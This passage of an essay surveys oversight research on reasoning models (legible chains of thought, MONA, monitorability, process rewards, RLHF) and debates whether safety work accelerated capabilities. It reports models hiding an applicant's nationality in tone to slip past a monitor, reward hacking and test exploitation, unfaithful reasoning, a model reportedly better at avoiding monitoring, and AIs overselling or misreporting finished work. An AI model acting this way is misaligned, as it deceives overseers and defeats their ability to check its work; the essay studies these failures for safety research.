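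*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the fall from 77.9% to 59.0% to the small number of examples. The fall does not isolate the effect of making reasoning readable, because the two models were also trained differently. R1-Zero reached 77.9% through reinforcement learning, while the model that scored 59.0% was the base model fine-tuned on the examples, before any reinforcement learning.

The finished models are a better comparison. R1 recovered fully on AIME and was well ahead of R1-Zero in programming, but it remained 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad and 4 points behind in science. Some of that gap may be a lasting effect of making the reasoning readable. But R1 had also trained on chat, writing and safety, so we can't separate the causes using the table.

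DeepSeek separately measured how keeping to one language affects performance. It added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, so a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9 on an English question. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward stopped the model from mixing languages. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly.

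Oversight had little to do with DeepSeek's decision to make its model's reasoning readable. Its paper calls the motive "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking in the first person. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek warned that this style might lead users to trust the model too much. The style makes reasoning easier to read, but it may not make mistakes easier to find.

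### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

A reader may understand every step of a plan and still miss where it leads. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, studies this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn a step whose only use is to make a later reward easier to get.

In one of their experiments, a model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program. The reward for the test cases depends on whether they are correct, not thorough, and the reward for the program depends on the share of them it passes. Suppose that thorough and trivial test cases both earn 0.9, but the program passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. The total reward is 1.5 with thorough test cases and 1.9 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial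 test cases.

MONA gives each step only its own reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. Writing test cases then earns 0.9 whether or not they are trivial, so the model gains nothing by making them trivial. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward than those trained the ordinary way, but their programs did better on separate, thorough tests. The setting was artificial, because the researchers had told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer in order to leave room for learning.

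In another test, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model could without using nationality.

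In these tests, the model lost only reward that the designers did not want it to earn. In other tasks, it could lose reward from good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say, for example, that MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn the AlphaGo move that baffled experts. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, because strategies that people do not understand still do limited harm. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that simply stores the expected outputs of the tests.

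The approval score must not depend on what happens after the step. When the researchers had a frozen model finish the task and based approval on the result, the loan model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. This rules out automatic step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from sampled outcomes.

### How legible reasoning models are

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared the reasoning of 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They collected 84,396 chains of thought, cut the correct ones off at many points, and gave each partial chain to one of two small models to finish. Their measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the cuts. Reasoning that skips steps scores poorly because a small model cannot fill them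 in.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly and came eleventh of 12 in transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility. Comparing the overall ranks of the 12 models gives a correlation of only −0.17, too weak to show that accuracy itself reduces legibility.

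Reasoning length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68. The tax may therefore consist partly of higher computing costs instead of lower accuracy. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per problem and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. A developer who shortens the reasoning to save money may remove steps that a weaker checker needs.

Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether a chain of thought was right. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was easier to judge than GPT-OSS-120B's. The judge's score, which combines how many errors it caught with how many of the errors it reported were real, was 0.63 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. Across the 12 models, higher transfer utility correlated with more accurate error reports in mathematics and logic. In science, the correlation disappeared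 after controlling for length, probably because checking a scientific claim requires facts that the small models lacked.

Existing reward models do not favour legible reasoning. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores of two ordinary reward models and of the Qwen team's process reward model had almost no correlation with transfer utility. Selecting answers with these tools, or training against them, therefore puts little or no pressure on a model to show its steps. The study did not test human readers, and it left out the leading companies' closed models because those companies publish only summaries of the reasoning.

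### Whether capabilities researchers would have built these methods

People trying to raise scores have little reason to invent a method that lowers them, so the legibility tax is useful evidence of what the oversight motive produced. Kirchner and colleagues' game scored about 20 points lower than simply rewarding right answers, and MONA gives up measured reward almost by definition. Safety researchers developed both, and Kim and Lee were solving a problem that Kirchner and colleagues had identified. Without oversight research, these methods would probably have appeared much later, if at all. The same reasoning implies that they did little to make reasoning models more capable.

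This argument does not apply to readable writing in general. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance in exchange for readable reasoning because users liked it. It also had a language model turn R1-Zero's reasoning into short, clear solutions, which it included in R1's training examples. Like Kim and Lee's method, this separates solving from explaining, but it uses no sneaky translator or verifier. A company selling a chatbot has good reason to want reasoning that reads well, but less reason to give up performance for reasoning in which a wrong step is easy to find.

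The verifier from the game is also useful to someone who cares only about scores. DeepSeek had rejected learned rewards for R1's reasoning partly because generators learn to exploit them. The game trains each new verifier on solutions that exploited earlier verifiers. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a single prover only for the verifier's score. The prover generally took longer to break the verifier in later rounds, although a pilot test found no clear gain in how well people could judge the solutions. DeepSeekMath-V2, which cites no oversight research, later used a similar training cycle.

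## The case for legible reasoning and its effect on reasoning models

Kirchner and colleagues wanted finished solutions that a weaker checker could follow. Other safety researchers also wanted AI systems to reach their conclusions by steps that people can read, so that an overseer could notice a bad plan and stop it. Developers began having language models write out their steps because it raised accuracy. The advocates of readable steps had more influence later, on how developers treated that text in training.

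### Stories with the author's thoughts attached

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, offered $1.2 million for help with its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI (2021) wanted to test whether training language models to write down their thoughts would make the models easier to understand, and perhaps more capable, "though this is not the goal". The training data would come from text adventures, games in which a player types an action and a dungeon master writes what happens next. Human authors would play the dungeon master and record their thoughts before each reply.

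In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout on the first day at a magical academy. The author writes in the notes that the player's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice of Morven, a fire mage, but doesn't know that Morven is fighting a zombie, so Lior will worry about a fire. Lior then says much the same aloud, as someone who had read the notes could have predicted. MIRI also planned to edit a model's thoughts and see whether the story changed to match. If it did, that would show that the thoughts were shaping the story and not just explaining it afterwards.

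Each story would have 1,000 steps, with about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story per step. That is 300,000 words, or about two months' work for a skilled author, and MIRI wanted roughly 100 such stories. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten and $1 million for the next hundred.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for plans that relied on readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence on whether they were possible. He also thought the data might make models better at keeping a story consistent, and that the method might spread to other tasks. MIRI's policy was to try such projects in private first, as it had done with this one in mid-2021. It then announced the project publicly because the work was going slowly, other groups were publishing related results, and the likely gain in capability seemed modest. MIRI shut the project down in May 2024, less than four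 months before OpenAI announced o1. R1-Zero later learned to write long chains of thought from answer checks alone, without the human-written thoughts that made MIRI's plan expensive.

### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Uesato and colleagues had drawn on the 2022 blog post "Supervise process, not outcomes" when they compared the two kinds of reward. The post was by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who worked at Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had seen an identical telescope unfold.

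They wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help you, a system might first clarify the question, then search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial with little risk of bias, discard those that weren't, and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or grade each step without waiting to see whether the final advice was good.

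Ought expected this to make AI more useful on questions whose outcomes take decades to appear or never do, such as the long-term effects of a policy. Training on results works best when feedback is quick, as it is when the goal is to keep people watching videos. Ought also thought that a system would have less room to tamper with how its results are measured if people understood what each part did.

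Ought also explained how its approach might lose. Once a system has a measurable goal, training all its parts together on that goal nearly always improves the score, and the parts then stop doing jobs that anyone can describe. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and Ought thought DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to train on results than to collect feedback on steps. A reader of the post objected that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the desired result. R1 later bore this out on mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a test suite specifies the result well.

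### Using written reasoning for oversight

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight". Prompting models to reason step by step had recently produced record scores on reasoning tests, and Lanham suggested that overseers could read the same text for signs of deception or power-seeking. For this to work, the written reasoning has to be what leads to the answer. Lanham wanted tests of whether it is, and models that could pass them. One idea was to use a network with fewer layers, which can do less computation internally and so depends more on what it writes.

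An overseer could then block an action if the reasoning behind it was unacceptable. Lanham also considered training models on human approval of their reasoning, but warned that this might push a model to obscure its reasoning or hide messages in it. Lanham's proposal was one of the first for reading a model's chain of thought, and the same worry later persuaded OpenAI not to apply this kind of training to it.

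### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

The practice itself spread because it improved performance. In 2021 Nye and colleagues at Google trained models to write out the intermediate steps of tasks such as long addition on a "scratchpad", because the models often failed when they had to answer directly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues, also at Google, showed that a large model could do this without special training. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting, and PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from about 18% to about 57%. They mentioned that the steps offer some view of how the model reached its answer, but the paper is mainly about the scores.

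The idea was older than either paper. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, recalled in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that several people outside OpenAI found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training GPT-3. Christiano thought the idea spread slowly because it did not yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3.

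In 2016, Christiano had also described a scheme in which models trained on human feedback solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and dividing up the work. So safety researchers were thinking about written reasoning early, and they may have taken part in OpenAI's discussion. But users discovered the technique on their own in 2020 just by trying the model on a problem it kept getting wrong. This is one of the clearest cases where a technique would have arrived without safety researchers.

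### Christiano's case for step-by-step agents

In the same essay, Christiano argued that agents built from language models are an unusually safe way to make powerful AI. He meant agents that split a job into parts people understand and pass readable text between those parts. At each step, such an agent takes an action that a person would rate highly as a way of pursuing the goal, so nobody has to define a numerical target that the agent could exploit. A well-organised agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which Christiano thought was less likely to be deceiving its developers.

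This argument could justify building better agents, which would also draw money into AI and shorten the time left to prepare. Christiano was ambivalent about that. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be made. He also guessed that a day later is worth at least twice as much as a day now, since researchers could study more dangerous systems and governments would be paying attention. On these guesses, the trade is about even. But he thought the time recovered could be anywhere from none to 0.9 of a day, and at the low end the trade is a loss. He advised people against improving agents as a way of making AI safer.

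Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the premise in a reply to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, which would make the systems hard to audit. He also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved. Christiano guessed that this kind of training would add little, probably less than training on human preferences had.

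Habryka was right about the training, since reinforcement learning on checked answers improved R1-Zero's mathematics far more than later training on preferences improved R1's. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became serious. But by 2025 OpenAI was reporting that its more capable reasoning models were getting better at exploiting flaws in their tasks, including through complex hacks in programming. Christiano did expect the gap between a model's instant answers and its answers after written reasoning to widen, and reasoning models have widened it a great deal.

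### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its chain of thought by changing the text. Suppose a model works out 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120, and a researcher replaces the 120 with 100. If the model still answers 120, it was not relying on that line. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner, Perez and colleagues (2023) found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. A capable model can often answer an easy question without the written steps, so the steps may not show how it reached the answer.

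Reasoning models also leave influences on their answers out of their chains of thought. Anthropic researchers gave models a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the model had used it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. An overseer who read only the chains of thought would usually have missed the hint's role in the answer.

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* replies that such tests set too high a standard. So many things influence an answer that listing them all would take an enormous number of words, and people also leave out a great deal when they explain their own decisions. The tests also mostly use simple questions. A model can take a hint without long reasoning, so the tests provide little evidence about plans that a model could not carry out without writing some of them down.

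### Why o1's chain of thought was hidden

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought but not the original. It wanted to be able to monitor the original, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It wrote that for this to work, "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". Without that training, the chain of thought might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see.

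OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the chain of thought. DeepSeek later found that a smaller model learned more from imitating R1's solutions than from its own reinforcement learning, so a rival could gain a lot from such text. Commercial reasons can explain why OpenAI hid the text, but they do less to explain why it held back from training it, since a company that wanted only to protect a secret could have hidden the text and trained it too.

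The same announcement says that OpenAI integrated its policies into the model's chain of thought and taught the model to reason about its safety rules. On difficult prompts, including attempts to get around those rules, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 71.4%. This training seems to be in tension with the promise. A developer can teach a model to recall a rule without penalising what it writes next, but the announcement does not explain how OpenAI separated the two. The promise also does not rule out rewards for correct steps, so it leaves open whether OpenAI used process supervision to train o1.

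In 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the strongest public claim of influence, in a post that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduces on its site. He wrote that the potential of faithful, interpretable chains of thought "has significantly influenced the design of our reasoning models, starting with o1-preview." Pachocki was in a position to know, and his statement fits what OpenAI said at the time. The influence he describes was mostly on what OpenAI refrained from doing, though. DeepSeek also left out rewards for individual steps, for practical reasons, but it trained R1's chain of thought to read well, which is the sort of pressure for users' benefit that OpenAI said it avoided.

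### The argument for monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues in July 2025, made the fullest case for protecting the chain of thought. Its 41 authors included Pachocki and staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, endorsed the paper.

Their main argument concerns how transformers work. Nearly all leading models are networks of this type. Information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and whatever the model works out near the top can get back to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A problem that needs 1,000 steps in sequence takes at least 17 passes through the stack, so the model must write down intermediate results at least 16 times.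 Because models first learn from human text, they tend to write these results in language that people can follow.

Legible reasoning gives an overseer something to read on hard tasks, but the important part may be missing. A model could write down harmless reasoning and do the rest internally, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. On easier tasks, monitoring works only because models happen to write out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe monitoring as one safety layer among several.

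They expected several changes in training to weaken it:

- Much more reinforcement learning on results could let the text drift away from ordinary English.
- Rewarding the chain of thought directly, even for being short or polite, could make it a worse guide to how the model decides.
- Training the final answer to please people could affect the reasoning too, because the same network writes both.
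- New designs could let a model do long reasoning internally, without writing any tokens.

They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version. They made no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to the public. If chains of thought were public, users would report alarming passages, and the company would then be tempted to train the model to write safer-looking ones.

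Later studies gave them some support. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said that models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought even when told to. In one OpenAI example, GPT-5.2 Thinking had to avoid a certain word in its reasoning, noted that it had already used the word, and then used it four more times. Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but models had less control when they thought for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the kind of tests Korbak and colleagues had asked for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended making monitorability a key measure in decisions about development and release.

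### From rewarding the steps to leaving them alone

Ought wanted developers to reward reasoning steps, and in 2023 OpenAI called process supervision "inherently safer". Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* described learning by process as perhaps the most promising path to safe and transparent systems, up to and somewhat beyond human ability. Two years later, safety researchers at the same companies were asking developers not to reward the chain of thought carelessly. Both groups wanted reasoning that people could read and trust, but they disagreed about whether a reward would produce it.

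A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described this as the collapse of a consensus and attributed it mainly to competition, since training on results had worked better. Training on results had also not produced the opaque reasoning that people feared. Models did learn to cheat, but the cheating was often explicit in their chains of thought.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied in the same discussion that there had never been such a consensus. He recalled perhaps five to ten people at his company, out of thousands, who favoured process rewards for safety reasons. Many people at OpenAI, he said, had wanted to avoid them precisely to keep pressure off the chain of thought. If his memory is right, OpenAI's staff were divided over process rewards around the time of *Let's Verify Step by Step* and o1. Shah himself still favoured process rewards for long,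 fuzzy tasks, the use MONA is designed for.

By 2025 researchers had found that rewarding a chain of thought for what it contains can make it less informative, and OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on it. For example, if a grader lowers the score whenever a model writes that it will skip a failing test, the model learns to write this less often but may still skip tests.

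The risk depends on what the text is for. In Ought's design, each step is a separate job whose result the next step uses, so a person who grades a step is grading the work itself. A reasoning model's chain of thought is closer to private notes, which the model can change to suit a grader while keeping the same plan, as long as it can hold enough of the plan in its internal computation. Korbak and colleagues still left room for rewarding steps if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the model only slightly harder to monitor.

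### How well the rule held

By 2026 developers had broken the rule, at least by accident. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, graders could see the chains of thought. These graders are language models that read a record of the model's work and give it a score, which feeds into the model's reward. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic had made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer at Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, mostly agreed with its analysis. Both companies accepted the rule and treated the grading as an error, but following the rule depended on details of the training system that nobody had checked in time.

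Avoiding such mistakes may not be enough to keep reasoning legible. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was better at avoiding monitoring than its predecessors and wrote out its reasoning less often. OpenAI said this was unintended and disputed a report in The Information that a new technique used to improve the model might have made its thoughts less transparent. Pachocki told reporters that monitoring would keep getting harder. A model that can do more in its layers before writing has less need to write out its reasoning, even if no grader ever reads its chain of thought.

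## The argument over what safety research gave to capabilities

Leaving o1's chain of thought untrained did not raise the model's scores. Verifiers, critics and process rewards are harder to classify as safety or capabilities work, because the same tool can help people oversee a model and improve its performance. Safety researchers disagree about whether they should build such tools at all.

### Krueger's objection

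A common example of why oversight must scale is an AI that runs a company. No person could judge all of its decisions, so people would need AI help to supervise it. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, argues that nobody should build such an AI. He wants developers to focus on AI that reliably does simpler work, which people feel able to judge without an AI assistant, and he wants broad agreement not to go further. On that view, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research, because methods for supervising work beyond human judgement mainly help developers build systems they should not build.

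He makes an exception for using the methods as an extra check. People could judge a system twice, once unaided and once with AI help, and release it only if they found it safe both times, so AI help could prevent a release but never justify one by itself.

Krueger worries less that using AI assistants to check AI systems helps capabilities than that it is circular. If developers trust a system because an assistant helped them check it, they need a reason to trust the assistant. They might have checked it with an earlier assistant, but the chain has to start with one that people have shown to be safe in some other way. He thinks nobody has such an assistant yet.

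One commenter went further and argued that safety researchers did not need to do this work, because companies seeking profit would make training models beyond human level a priority as soon as it looked possible. The commenter would still have safety researchers work on supervision tied to human values, such as judging people's wellbeing better than people can, but would leave general methods to the companies.

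That prediction has held up well in mathematics. DeepSeek built its proof verifier without citing any oversight research, and OpenAI's olympiad team chose to work on hard-to-verify tasks. But companies have the most reason to fix faults that benchmarks or customers reveal, and an expert can usually find the flaw in an olympiad proof. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* places the main difficulty in later systems, whose faults people can no longer detect reliably. Companies have little commercial reason to fix those faults, because few customers would leave over mistakes they don't notice.

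### The danger of supervising only results

Another respondent, probably Paul Christiano, shares Krueger's fear but blames the size of models. On this view, a model capable of running a company is dangerous even if no one uses it for that, because anyone who fine-tunes it could cause a catastrophe, and so could a small quirk in its behaviour. The respondent argues that people who want to avoid this should agree to stop training larger models, and that making a model of a given size more useful might reduce the risk.

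The reply also warns against continuing to scale up models while training them only on tasks where the outside world supplies the feedback. Such models would get increasingly good at predicting and manipulating whatever the feedback measures, which would make reward hacking or deception more likely.

Training on checked answers, as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, comes close to this. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI systems oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks other than ordinary programming, and where a program cannot easily check the result. These are one researcher's observations, not a controlled comparison, and training on results may not be the only cause. Still, the faults are most common on the tasks that scalable oversight is meant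 for. But they are far from the catastrophe in the warning, since the researcher agrees that the models will generally admit their mistakes when asked directly.

Krueger answered that the two norms support each other, because people worried enough to stop building larger models would probably also restrict what models are trained to do. He thought that without reinforcement learning or similar training, developers might not get agents for a long time. A commenter pointed out that a model that only answers questions becomes an agent once a program repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the reply. Krueger conceded that somebody else would build that program.

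### Would companies adopt the method anyway?

Early in 2025 Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind called for more work on MONA, which rewards only steps that an overseer approves, and on training schemes such as debate. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, replied that such research would change little. He argued that companies will use the methods that improve capability whatever safety researchers do, because these techniques are easy to find, and will ignore the rest because the evidence that they reduce risk is weak. Roger said he had low confidence in this, and later added that he had been at least somewhat wrong.

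The dilemma leaves out methods that would help but are too much trouble for a company to develop from scratch. In Shah's example, a coding agent learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The developers do not notice, and when the programs later fail, they conclude that nobody can anticipate everything and patch each failure separately. An agent trained with MONA would not have learned the habit, and its code would have fewer bugs, but the developers would have no particular reason to try MONA. If they first tried it when they needed it, Shah expected it to work badly, because nobody had studied how to give approval scores that keep performance high. He expected debate to be difficult too, since it involves training models against each other and getting many small design decisions right.

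Roger found this plausible, but he thought that if companies could see long-term rewards causing trouble, they would switch to short-term ones without reading papers about it.

The history of these tools supports parts of the dilemma. DeepSeek adopted step rewards when they seemed to raise scores and dropped them when the gains did not justify the computation. Nobody has documented a company using prover–verifier games, which lower accuracy. Shah's own paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of its time.

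Leaving the chain of thought untrained is the exception. It raises no score, yet OpenAI adopted the practice for o1-preview, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic treated their departures from it as mistakes. The practice was also easy to adopt, since a company had to refrain from a kind of training rather than run a new one. Safety research therefore seems able to change what companies do when the change is easy to make and the argument for it is good. MONA's advocates, by contrast, would have to persuade a company to give up measured reward.

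### If we don't, someone else will

Krueger accepted that scalable oversight research might still be justified because others would do it anyway, but he wanted people to treat that argument with "extreme caution". The argument stops being true at some point, which differs between kinds of research. One researcher's refusal to build a tool changes nothing if 50 groups are building it, but if only two are, it could delay the tool considerably and might help establish a norm against building it.

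The fullest argument over replaceability concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model learned from people's preferences. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers needed the basic method working before they could study how it fails or build debate and similar schemes on it. He thought RLHF had contributed little to companies' revenue, and that as its effect on revenue grew, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it.

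A critic objected that if others would have done the same work, Christiano's contribution was neutral at best. Christiano replied that in most of science, the main effect anyone has is to do something sooner or in a different way. By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would also be neutral, because somebody would have done it eventually.

Suppose that a tool makes progress 5% faster, and that safety researchers deliver it six months early. Progress gains 5% of six months, or about nine days. Researchers also get six more months to study how the tool fails, which could be worth the faster progress, but only if they use the time. If others would have done the work anyway, its benefit shrinks along with its harm, so nobody can use that argument to excuse the harm and still claim the whole benefit. Oliver Habryka, who had also disputed Christiano's case for agents, complained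 that people did this, telling him both that RLHF was not holding back commercial products and that the work would probably not happen if they didn't do it.

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days. Habryka's estimate was much higher. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, or 2% to 5% of a total he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought a rise of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, while Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. On Habryka's figures, RLHF would account for at least one to two months of that.

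Habryka took the bad behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as a sign that imitation was no substitute for RLHF. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it for a few months without RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. Others blamed the quality of Microsoft's training, because earlier models trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, where users planted text to provoke it. With so many differences, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF alone.

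Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who counts as an independent developer. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives too, and that the only other company with such a system, Anthropic, had hired many of the same people. He wanted an example from a team with no connection to Christiano.

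The objection Christiano found most compelling was that he had started too soon. He had expected debate, and methods that split a task into parts, to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

### Motives and precursors

The dates when other versions of these tools appeared are firmer evidence than guesses, in days or weeks, of how much safety research sped up capabilities. The table gives the motive behind each tool and the earliest similar work that wasn't aimed at oversight.

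| Tool | Stated motive | Earliest version without an oversight aim | Time between them | Known use in reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifiers | Higher scores (Cobbe and colleagues, October 2021) | Collins's reranker for parsing, 2000; in mathematics, Shen, Yin and colleagues, September 2021 | 21 years earlier; one month earlier | OpenAI used a "learned scoring function" to choose among o1's answers, but has not said how it trained it |
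| Process rewards | Oversight and accuracy (Uesato and colleagues, 2022; Lightman and colleagues, 2023) | Li and colleagues' step verifier, 2022 | Five months before DeepMind's work, about a year before OpenAI's | DeepSeek tried them for R1 and dropped them; OpenAI has not said whether o1 used them |
| Critics | Helping people find flaws (Saunders and colleagues, June 2022) | Self-Refine and Reflexion, March 2023 | Nine months later | Kimi k1.5's answer checker reasons in writing, a design its paper supports by citing CriticGPT |
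| Weak-to-strong training | Supervising models more capable than people (Burns and colleagues, 2023) | Students at least as capable as their teachers, 2018 | Five years earlier | None documented |
| Prover–verifier games | Solutions that people can check (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) | None known; the nearest is DeepSeekMath-V2's cycle of retraining its verifier, 2025 | About a year later | DeepSeekMath-V2, which does not cite the game |
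| Untrained chain of thought | Keeping the text useful for monitoring (OpenAI, 2024) | None as a policy; DeepSeek left the content of R1-Zero's reasoning unrewarded for practical reasons, 2025 | Four months later | o1-preview and later OpenAI models, with accidental breaches |

Outcome verifiers hardly belong in the dispute, since the best-known one was not built for oversight. Process rewards and weak-to-strong training both had earlier, less developed versions by people without an oversight motive.

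The nine-month figure in the row for critics is approximate. Self-Refine cites the OpenAI paper, but a simple form of the same loop, program repair guided by compiler errors, dates from 2020.

The methods in the last two rows have no precursor, which is expected because they don't improve scores. DeepSeek later did something similar in each case, but for practical reasons.

### Data, people and measures

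Comparing methods by date leaves out other things that passed between the two fields, such as data. Researchers with no interest in oversight trained on PRM800K and tested on the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had set aside. The data gave capabilities researchers no new ideas, but it made their experiments cheaper and easier to compare. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1-Zero uses none of this data.

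People moved as well, and Christiano's history of RLHF describes how one project went from safety research into a product. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to train on judgements from real people instead of simulated judgements. Geoffrey Irving joined that year and in 2018 started a larger team to apply the method to language models. The team had to build much of the software for training them while others at OpenAI were building GPT-2. After a second paper, Ryan Lowe led the work of putting the method into production, and his group became a separate team. Jan Leike took over the original team when Christiano left in early 2021. By then safety researchers had assembled much of OpenAI's staff and software for training large models against a learned reward.

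DeepSeek developed similar skills while trying to improve its own models, so a company does not need a safety team to acquire them.

Safety researchers' largest contribution to capabilities may have been their work on scaling. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, Chris Olah recalled that OpenAI's scaling work had been part of the safety team that Amodei started, because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Amodei agreed. Christiano thought critics of safety researchers' influence had a stronger case about their part in training language models than about RLHF. He rejected the stronger claim that GPT itself began as a safety project. Google researchers invented the transformer, and Alec Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment.

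Safety research can also take resources away from capabilities. Dan H, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported hearing OpenAI employees complain that the superalignment team had too much computing power. That is hearsay, but any computing power the team used to test CriticGPT or prover–verifier games was unavailable for training the next product.

Oversight researchers also measured how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning, which others had mostly left unmeasured. Uesato and colleagues counted such cases because they are failures for oversight. Alibaba's Qwen team later used the same kind of count to explain why a stricter checker can do worse at picking answers. Capabilities researchers would probably have needed the measure eventually, since final-answer accuracy cannot explain that result.

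### Making AI better at safety research

By 2026 some safety researchers were openly proposing to improve certain abilities. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike had already asked how developers can fully draw out a model's ability on fuzzy tasks with no single correct answer, and he named scalable oversight as one approach. Scalable oversight described that way is capabilities research by definition, and Krueger's label is accurate. Whether developers should want the ability remains in dispute.

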